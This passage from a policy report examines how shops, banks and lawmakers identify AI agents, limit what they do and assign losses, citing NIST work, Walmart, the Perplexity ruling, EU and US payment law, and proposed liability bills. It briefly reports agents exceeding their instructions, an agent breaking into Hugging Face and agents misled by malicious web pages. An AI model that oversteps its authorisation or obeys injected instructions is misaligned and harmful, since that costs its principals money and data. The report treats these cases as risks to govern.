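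If the agent tried to order 100 signs for $3,000, step 5 would fail, and the shop could refuse or contact the owner. The shop could also let any agent read its prices but require a credential for an order. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called SAGA that makes a similar distinction, separating permission to contact an agent from authorisation of later requests.

| Question | What answers it here | What the shop still doesn't know |
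|---|---|---|
| Is this an agent? | The signature on the web request | Whether visitors who don't sign are people |
| Whose agent is it? | The delegation credential | Whether the owner is honest |
| What may it do? | The permissions in the credential, and the shop's rules | Whether the owner set sensible limits, or the agent understood the task |

### Standards work in 2026

The steps above combine several proposals that no common standard yet joins. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST proposed a project to show companies how to apply existing identity standards to agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for public comments on basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity should contain and whether that information should change with each task. They also asked how an agent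 could prove its authority for a specific action.

The standards under consideration include OAuth, OpenID Connect, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. Another candidate, SCIM, could help companies create and cancel agents' identities across many systems.

NIST decided to start with agents inside organisations, which have more control over them, and to leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. Starting there is sensible, but it excludes the sign shop, which has to deal with strangers' agents.

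Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a talk given in November, that the proposal drew more than 600 formal responses. The description still referred to the demonstration project as planned. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told NIST that the identity systems developers have put in place for agents do not match what people expect of them. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, had published its own guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), in March.

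NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August blog post that draws on the public comments, explains why consumers' agents are harder to identify. A company can issue identities to its own agents but has little control over a customer's agent, especially one that logs in with the customer's password. The FIDO Alliance, which now maintains AP2, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

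NIST published a second post in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). By then, several large companies had set their own rules.

### Banks that block outside agents

On 13 October 2026 Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told investors that the bank would not let every outside agent into customers' accounts. He argued that unrestricted access would put customers and the bank at unacceptable risk (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*). *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab also block unauthorised agents from moving customers' money. *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds Morgan Stanley to the list.

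Some customers give agents their bank passwords. The bank then sees a correct login, and its records show the customer moving the money. If the agent pays the wrong person, the bank can't easily tell whether the customer gave a bad instruction, the agent misunderstood the instruction, or a thief used the password.

There is less public evidence about how often this causes harm. According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), Axios reported that some outside agents had reached customer accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify this. Cross reports that Schwab blocks a double-digit number of attempts each week. That is very few for a large broker. Perhaps few customers let agents try to move money, but the count can include only agents that Schwab recognised.

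With a block like this, the bank doesn't need to find out whose agent is asking or what the customer allowed, because it refuses regardless. This preserves the bank's chance to refuse, but it also stops customers who chose their agent carefully and gave it clear instructions from using it. Dimon's wording leaves room for approved agents, which the bank would have to identify.

The bakery's agent could still pay for the sign by card, even if it can't log in to the bakery's bank account. Cross reports that the payments processor FIS has recommended that agents pay this way, using limited virtual cards. Such a card seems better for the bakery anyway, because an agent with the bank password might reach the whole account.

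### Walmart's separate entrance for agents

Walmart has chosen to admit agents under conditions. Its 21 October announcement, *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026), introduced Agent Profiles, an agent connection called the Agent Gateway, and new terms for AI agents.

Customers can use a Walmart Agent Profile to require approval for every purchase or to let the agent buy alone up to a limit, such as $50 or $100 (The Straits Times, *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, 2026). The agent never sees the card number, and Walmart keeps the agent's orders separate from the customer's own (Rijo, *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits*, 2026).

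The Gateway gives agents a route designed for software. EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026) reports that Walmart says its ordinary website can be slow and error-prone for them. Walmart planned to start the Gateway as a trial for companies and developers, and expected to offer the profiles within a month of the announcement.

The profiles would let a shop answer all three questions about its own orders. An order placed through a profile comes from an agent, the profile belongs to a known customer, and the customer has set its limit. The profiles would also keep the four functions of a checkpoint, although a customer who chooses a spending limit gives up the pause for purchases under that limit. A malicious web page that misleads the agent can't raise the limit, because Walmart enforces it.

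But a Walmart limit covers only Walmart, so limits at several shops could add up to more than the owner's budget, as Stripe's per-provider limits can. Retailers also differ on whether and how agents may enter, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). Without a shared standard, owners may have to set up a new profile at every shop, and those who find that tedious may go back to giving the agent a password.

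### Amazon and Perplexity

Unlike Walmart, Amazon blocks third-party agents, The Straits Times reports. It has also gone to court over an agent from the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The companies' public dispute began in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026).

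In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order that kept the assistant out of Amazon accounts. On 4 August the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. The decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation.

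The judges held that the assistant is a tool and that it is the shopper who gains access (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Comet runs on the shopper's computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. Amazon's claim under a California computer crime law failed for the same reason.

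The court also said the injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the lower court, where the appeals judges sent it back.

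The ruling doesn't require Amazon to serve agents. Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service and try to detect and block agents by technical means. If the access is legally the shopper's, Amazon could also act against shoppers who break its terms, for example by closing their accounts, but it would lose a customer each time.

The decision also may not apply to every agent. It concerned one that works through a browser on the user's own machine, whereas many background agents visit websites from their supplier's servers. A court might decide that the supplier is the one accessing the website when an agent runs on its servers. The decision binds only federal courts in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states.

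### What a verified identity proves

Someone can register an agent in their own name and then use it to commit fraud. An honest owner's agent can also follow instructions hidden in a web page while its signatures remain valid. Identification helps others find the responsible person afterwards and may deter people who don't want to be found.

How useful identification is to a shop depends on which agents choose to identify themselves. Suppose agents send a shop 10,000 orders, of which 100 are fraudulent, and 90% of the honest agents sign their requests but only half of the fraudulent ones do.

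| | Honest orders | Fraudulent orders | Share that is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 8,910 | 50 | 0.6% |
| Unsigned | 990 | 50 | 4.8% |

An unsigned order is about nine times as likely to be fraudulent, so it deserves a closer look. But if the shop refused all unsigned orders, it would turn away about 20 honest customers for each fraud it stopped, and it would still accept the 50 signed frauds. If signing were easy and anonymous, every fraudster would soon do it and the difference in risk would disappear. Signatures are most useful when a new identity is hard to get and a bad record stays attached to it, as with publishers in tool marketplaces.

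*Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that identifiers can also be stolen. NIST points out that anyone who obtains an ordinary access key can use it, because the key doesn't prove who holds it. The random number in the sign shop's check guards against a copied credential, but not against an attacker who controls the owner's computer and can use the agent's key.

### Agents that don't identify themselves

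An agent with a browser and its owner's password can look much like a person, and no signature standard forces it to identify itself as an agent. Open-weight models make this harder to prevent. Their developers publish the files, so anyone can run one on their own computer without depending on an AI company that could register the agent or shut it down.

Supporters of delegation can reply that the shop doesn't need to know the model or its supplier. South and colleagues intend their approach to work whether an agent runs locally or on a company's servers. If the bakery's owner ran an open-weight model in the back office, an identity provider could still vouch for the owner, and the shop would know whom to contact. This works only for operators willing to take part, since a criminal would not ask for a credential.

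A shop can still limit what unidentified visitors do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that services that expect to deal only with agents could require an identifier before any interaction. This will be harder for services that also deal with people and ordinary software, because most traditional programs don't have these identifiers. If the sign shop rejected every unsigned visitor, it would also reject its human customers.

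For risky actions, a shop could instead apply the same safeguards to everyone, so that it doesn't have to guess correctly whether a visitor is human. For example, a fingerprint check before a large payment protects the account owner whether a person, a declared agent or a disguised agent filled the cart.

A shop that bans every agent that identifies itself shuts out honest developers and encourages dishonest ones to hide their agents. Walmart's approach gives developers a reason to be open, because an agent that uses the official route should be faster and make fewer mistakes. Banks have a stronger case for a strict ban, since a wrong transfer can empty an account, but they could reduce password sharing by offering customers a limited way to connect an agent.

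### Privacy

If the bakery's agent showed the same identifier everywhere, companies could combine their records. They might learn that the bakery had checked the price of a new oven, asked about a loan and read about closing a business in the same week. Websites already track people in similar ways, but an identifier tied to a verified name would be more accurate and harder to delete.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that identifiers could also help attackers target particular agents and their users. The false product claims that Louck and colleagues tested, for instance, worked on Google's models but almost never on another company's. A dishonest shop that could see which model a visitor used would know when to make such claims. Even an honest shop might raise the price of the $30 sign if the agent revealed that its spending limit was $40.

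One reply is to disclose only what a transaction requires. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* describes agents that reveal selected attributes depending on who is checking them. The bakery's agent could prove that its spending limit covers a $30 purchase without revealing the limit, and use a different identifier at each shop. The identity provider would know that all the identifiers belonged to the bakery and could disclose this in response to a lawful request.

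Another reply is to require identification only where an agent could do significant harm. *IDs for AI Systems* concludes that identifiers seem most warranted when an AI system could have a large effect on the world, as when it makes financial transactions or contacts real people. For the bakery, the two replies together might look like this:

| What the agent does | What it shows | What stays private |
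|---|---|---|
| Reads a price list | Nothing | The owner, the agent's supplier and the budget |
| Opens a free test account | An identifier used only at that company | The owner's name |
| Buys the $30 sign | Proof that its limit covers $30, and a delivery address | The limit and the rest of the budget |
| Rents 200 AI chips | The owner's verified identity and direct confirmation | Purchases elsewhere |

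These protections have limits. Even if the agent hides the bakery's name, the delivery address identifies it, and the identity provider may see every shop where the owner's agent uses a credential. Separate identifiers also make it harder for companies to notice misuse spread across several services. A person who opens one free account at each of 100 services would look like 100 different customers. Someone who can see all the accounts, such as the identity provider, would have to look for this pattern, which would reduce the privacy the separate identifiers were meant to protect.

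### Excluding competitors

Whoever decides which agents are trustworthy also influences which companies can sell them. If most shops admitted agents from only three large suppliers, a new developer would struggle to find customers even if its agent were safer. Amazon offers its own AI shopping tools, so it benefits commercially from keeping competing agents out, even if it also has security reasons for doing so. Cloudflare helped write the Web Bot Auth proposal and also sells websites software that blocks automated visitors, which gives it considerable influence over which agents get in.

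Registration costs favour large companies too. If a certificate cost an agent's supplier $20,000 a year, a company with a million users would pay two cents per user, while one with 100 users would pay $200 per user. A volunteer who shared an agent for free would probably not apply.

Retailers can fairly reply that they have to deal with the consequences of bad orders, and that nobody expects a shop to admit every visitor on any terms. They could address much of the competition objection by publishing their conditions, applying them equally to their own agents, and giving reasons when they refuse an agent. They could also accept credentials from several independent identity providers, so that a small developer's agent could enter using its user's credential, without a separate agreement with every retailer.

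Each shop would still choose which providers to trust, and a shop that sells its own agent has a reason to trust only a few.

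## Laws that require a human decision or assign the loss

Walmart, Amazon and the banks chose their own policies on agents and can change them at any time. A law can limit that choice by requiring a checkpoint, as Europe does when it makes banks confirm online payments with their customers. A law can instead make a particular person or company pay when something goes wrong, and let them work out which checkpoints are worth building. Lawmakers who require a checkpoint have to know where to put it. Liability leaves that decision to people who know the system better, but it changes their behaviour only if they foresee the harm and could afford to pay for it.

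### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that screen job applicants, score people's creditworthiness or grade students, and AI safety components in products such as lifts. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it misbehaves, override its output and stop it. Another article requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

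For most high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that someone be able to reject the system's decision, but it doesn't require anyone to review or approve each one. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

An agent that builds websites or buys flyers isn't high-risk. But if the bakery were in Lyon and its owner used the same general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, that use would be high-risk. The bakery could also take on the legal duties of the system's maker, because it would be using the agent for a purpose its supplier never intended.

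The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Once they apply, a large company that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

### Payment approval in Europe

European law already requires a checkpoint called strong customer authentication for most online payments. The customer has to confirm the payment with two different kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The customer sees the amount and the payee, and the approval code stops working if either changes. A criminal who intercepted a bakery's approval for a €58 payment to a printer couldn't use it to send €580 to someone else.

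The check seems to work against theft. An August 2024 joint report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found that card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the check may not apply. Cross-border payments also carry other risks, which probably explain some of the difference. The check is less effective against criminals who trick customers into approving a payment.

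These rules are an awkward fit for purchases made while the customer is absent. One option is for the customer to approve an agreement that lets a shop charge the card later without another check. This works for subscriptions, where the shop starts each payment. It also suits an agent that reorders flour from the same mill, but not one that searches different shops for the cheapest printer.

Some payments can also be exempt from the check. Banks can skip it for online payments of up to €30, but only until the unchecked payments exceed five in a row or €100 in total, depending on which limit the bank uses. If the bakery's agent made its 40 purchases at €30 each on one card, the bank would have to ask the owner again before the tenth. Banks can also skip the check for payees on a list the customer has approved and for payments that their fraud software rates as low-risk.

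A customer can approve a maximum for some card payments before the final price is known, as hotels often require. A signed instruction to pay a named printer up to €50 is similar. An instruction to buy from any suitable printer is harder to treat the same way, because there is no payee to tie the approval to. It is also unclear whether a signature that the agent adds days later could count as the customer's own approval.

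In Europe, a bank can skip this check for convenience, but at its own risk. If the payment turns out to be unauthorised, a consumer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently.

### Singapore's guidelines for financial companies

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, puts the checkpoint before an agent goes live. According to Cross, it issued its final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026, and they take effect a year later. A bank that runs payment agents will have to list them in an inventory, assess their risks and show that its board oversees the agents.

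An inventory records which agents the bank has, and the risk assessment gives somebody a chance to refuse a badly designed agent. Neither can pause a particular payment. The regulator's guidelines don't have the force of law, so a bank that departs from them commits no offence, but the regulator can consider the departure when it judges how well the bank manages risk.

The guidelines apply to financial companies, not to their customers. If a bank in Singapore offered the bakery a payment agent, the agent would belong in the bank's inventory. If the owner gave an outside agent the bakery's password, the bank might not know the agent existed.

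### Who pays in the US for an agent's bad purchase

The main protections in US payment law cover payments the customer did not authorise, not poor choices by somebody the customer authorised to pay. For credit cards, federal law caps the customer's loss at $50 when the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A separate law, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers consumers' debit cards and bank accounts.

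Under the official commentary on the debit rules, a customer who gives a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person spends more than the customer allowed, until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer make payments. An owner who gives a card to an AI agent is in a similar position, although the regulators wrote the rule about people.

Credit card law can lead to the same result. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500, but the associate charged about $5,300. The cardholder had also written to American Express asking it not to let the account go above $1,000. An Alabama appeals court still held that the $50 cap didn't protect him, because he had handed over the card voluntarily. Under that reasoning, a spending limit that an owner only mentions to an agent offers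 little legal protection, so a limit on the payment token is safer.

The table applies these rules to an agent. The last two rows are predictions, because courts have decided few cases about agents.

| What happens | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief steals a credit card and uses it | The bank or merchant, apart from up to $50 |
| The printer never delivers the flyers | The printer, if the customer disputes the charge in time |
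| The agent stays within its limit but buys unsuitable flyers | The customer, unless the printer accepts returns |
| The agent spends $80 after the customer told it to stop at $50 | The customer, in most cases |
| A malicious web page makes the agent pay a stranger | Unclear, because the customer authorised the agent but not the stranger |

The bakery has less protection than a family would. The debit rules don't cover business accounts, and some of the rights to dispute credit card charges are only for consumers. For a transfer from a business account, who bears the loss under state law usually depends on whether the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that the customer had agreed to. A bank that received the correct password and code will often have met that standard.

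Wagman says no rule clearly assigns the loss when an agent pays with permission but ignores what the customer wanted. The supplier's model may have misread a clear instruction, or the merchant's agent may have persuaded it to accept worse terms. Cross writes that card network rules currently make merchants bear the loss from disputed agent purchases by default. That may describe how banks handle many fraud claims, but it gives merchants little reason to accept a loss when they can show a valid signed purchase record.

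Wagman suggests assigning losses in advance to whoever could prevent them most cheaply. The card industry did something similar with chip cards. It made companies that hadn't adopted the chip pay for certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave shops a strong reason to buy new terminals. For agents, a card network could make a wallet provider pay if its wallet accepted two purchases under a mandate meant for one, since the wallet can easily check for this. Losses from an agent's bad judgement are harder to assign. The agent's supplier can improve the model, but if the agent is ordering flyers, only its owner knows that they have to survive rain.

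Companies can't escape responsibility by blaming their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger. The bakery has the reverse problem, because the customer sent the agent.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has a different gap, because it generally requires intent. After the Perplexity ruling, the headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) stated that an agent can't violate hacking law but its user might. Holding the user liable helps when the user asked for a break-in, but *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that it helps much less when nobody did. By mid-October, prosecutors had filed no criminal charges over the Hugging Face break-in, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges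 Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026).

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the hacking law. It would cover operators, who use or deploy agents, and developers, who build them. The most detailed account of its terms is a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards to stop its agent from hacking and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. Developers of leading models already test whether their models can hack, so they could rarely deny knowing. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. A court might ask, for example, whether the developer had software outside the model that could stop an attack.

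The test for operators is less clear. According to 葉, it combines knowledge with recklessness. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley planned to make users liable for "reckless deployment". Recklessness normally means ignoring a serious risk that one is aware of, which is easier to prove than knowing that the harm will happen. If the bakery's owner tells an agent to get a rival's customer list "whatever it takes" and ignores a warning that it is guessing passwords, that looks reckless. An owner who had no warning before the agent broke into a website probably isn't reckless.

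The Justice Department and state attorneys general could both bring cases. In the title of his press release, Murphy says developers must prioritise safety "or Face Prison Time". But the bill concerns hacking, so it would not cover an agent that buys 1,000 useless flyers or signs the bakery up for an expensive host.

The bill hasn't become law, and reports differ on whether it had been introduced by the start of October. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the senators had announced plans to introduce it, while Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had already done so. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the senators will have to start again in the next one.

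The bill's prospects look uncertain. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two other AI safety bills. Roll Call reports that at a hearing the day before the announcement, most of Hawley's Republican colleagues stressed the need to keep up with China. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that AI developers shouldn't be exempt from liability, according to Cross.

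Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that victims could already try legal routes including state laws on civil wrongs and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that current law may offer no clear answer. Ohm also wants victims to have an explicit right to sue developers and deployers over an agent's cyberattack. LaCasse reports that Ohm recommends strict liability for serious injuries or deaths, which means a company pays even if it was careful.

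Strict liability would avoid arguments over what a reasonable safeguard is. It would also give developers a reason to look for precautions that no court or regulator has thought of. But a developer would pay for some harms it couldn't have prevented, and might respond by withdrawing useful products.

### Rule 15c3-5 and Knight Capital

Stock trading had a similar problem about 15 years earlier. Some stockbrokers let high-speed trading firms send orders to exchanges under the brokers' names without checking the orders. Software could place thousands of orders before anyone at the broker noticed a mistake. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, banned this unchecked access with Rule 15c3-5.

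The rule requires brokers to run automatic checks before an order reaches the market. The software must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that seem to be mistakes because of their price or size or because they look like duplicates. The broker must control the checks itself and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply. The rule doesn't require a person to approve each order, which would be impossible at the speed at which orders arrive.

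Knight Capital, one of the largest US stock traders, had to follow this rule on 1 August 2012. The SEC later reconstructed what went wrong:

1. Knight had prepared new trading software, but a technician copied it to only seven of eight servers. Nobody checked the work.
2. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never removed it.
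3. When the market opened, the signal switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the counter that told it to stop and hadn't retested it.
4. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers. The signal then switched on Power Peg there too.

Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million and needed a $400 million rescue within days. Its trades also affected other investors by moving the prices of dozens of stocks.

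Knight had warnings and limits, but they didn't stop the orders. Before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight relied on people watching a screen instead of software that connected the limit to the orders. As a result, the account reached about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold short.

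In October 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. An automatic limit connected to the orders, the kind of control the rule was meant to bring about, would have stopped most of the damage. The rule required "reasonably designed" controls but left Knight to choose the details, and the SEC found the weaknesses only after the loss.

Liability didn't prevent the failure either. Knight stood to lose its own money, and the eventual fine was less than 3% of what the mistake cost it, so it probably had enough incentive to be careful. But it hadn't imagined that an unused piece of code would start trading. One disaster can't show how well the rule works overall, because orders that brokers stop rarely make the news.

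An agent's purchases resemble those trades in that many small ones can add up before anyone reacts. But much of the rule depends on features of the stock market that don't apply to agents.

| | Stock orders | Actions by agents |
|---|---|---|
| What software can check | Price, quantity, and the customer's total exposure | Payments, but also contracts, messages, software and access to data |
| Who can run the check | A licensed broker that every order must pass through | Many banks, shops, hosts and wallets, none of which sees everything |
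| How to measure harm | Mostly in money | Sometimes money, but also leaked data or a dangerous product |
| How to undo a mistake | Exchanges can cancel some clearly mistaken trades | Often impossible once data or goods have gone |

A payment company could enforce the bakery's $500 budget with a check like the one in Rule 15c3-5, if all the agent's payments went through that company. The check would miss a free account that gives the agent access to customers' addresses. To catch that, lawmakers would also have to require checks by hosts and marketplaces, and specify what they should look for.

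### Approvals that nobody considers

A law can require a person to oversee an AI system but can't easily make that person pay attention. When routine prompts are frequent, reviewers approve nearly all of them, and Article 14's warning about automation bias won't change that by itself. A company could give a trained overseer a stop button but send them so many cases that they never use it.

Regulators could test how well human overseers catch errors instead of only checking that the overseers exist. In airport security, software already adds images of fake weapons to the X-ray screen and records whether the screener notices. A regulator could similarly require companies to plant a few bad decisions among an AI system's recommendations and report how many the overseers caught. Companies might train people to spot the planted cases, but a poor result would still show that a checkpoint wasn't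 working.

Liability can also produce empty approvals. A supplier that fears lawsuits may ask for approval of everything so that it can later point out that the customer clicked "approve". The bakery's owner would be interrupted more often without gaining any real control. To prevent this, the law could allow an approval as a defence only if the customer had a fair chance to understand the risk.

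### Costs for small firms

Both methods tend to cost small firms more relative to their size. Suppose documenting a system and paying someone to oversee it costs €50,000 a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with sales of €100 million, but 10% for one with sales of €500,000.

The EU gives small companies simpler paperwork and caps their fines at the lower of €15 million and 3% of revenue, while larger companies face the higher of the two. The firm with sales of €500,000 could therefore be fined at most €15,000, which is less than a year of oversight would cost. The firm would still have a reason to comply, because regulators can also force an unsafe system off the market, but lower fines for small firms weaken the deterrent.

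Liability imposes legal bills and insurance costs, even on developers that win their cases. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin proposed treating AI systems as products in their 2025 AI LEAD Act, so that people could sue over harm. Durbin said in a release from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, that the bill would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objected that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy.

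A standard of reasonable care answers part of that objection, because courts can expect less of a volunteer than of OpenAI. Developers of open-weight models have a stronger objection, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies. It is hard to say what safeguard would be reasonable for these developers, other than not publishing the model.

### Losses too large to pay

A company can lose only what it has. If an accident has probability p and would cause a loss L, and the company has assets A, its expected payment is at most

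p × the smaller of L and A.

Suppose a developer with $10 million in assets faces a one-in-a-thousand chance that its agent will do $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million, but the developer expects to pay only $10,000. If it cares only about its own money, it won't buy a $100,000 safeguard that would remove the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent ten times its price in expected harm. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

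Another defendant could pay the rest. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer may be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or out of the court's reach, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The bill counts somebody who uses an AI product in their own business as a deployer, so the bakery could owe damages for a flaw it had no way of finding. It would probably have even less money than the developer. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, but it wouldn't help them collect from a developer that can't pay. Liability firebreaks have the same weakness if the company that accepts responsibility can't pay.

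Governments can require insurance instead. US nuclear plants have to buy private cover and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these would pay out more than $10 billion. Insurers also have a reason to inspect their customers and charge careless ones more. But they price risks from past losses, and there are few cases of AI agents doing severe harm. The nuclear scheme also caps what the industry pays, so victims of a large enough accident would depend on Congress for the rest.

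The threat of prison in the AI Agent Accountability Act could influence executives whose company can't pay. Prosecutors would still have to prove fault, which takes time and good records. If somebody used an agent to help start a pandemic, neither a conviction nor a payment would undo the deaths. For harm on that scale, a check before the act, such as mandatory screening of DNA orders, is the better legal tool, even though it burdens many honest customers.
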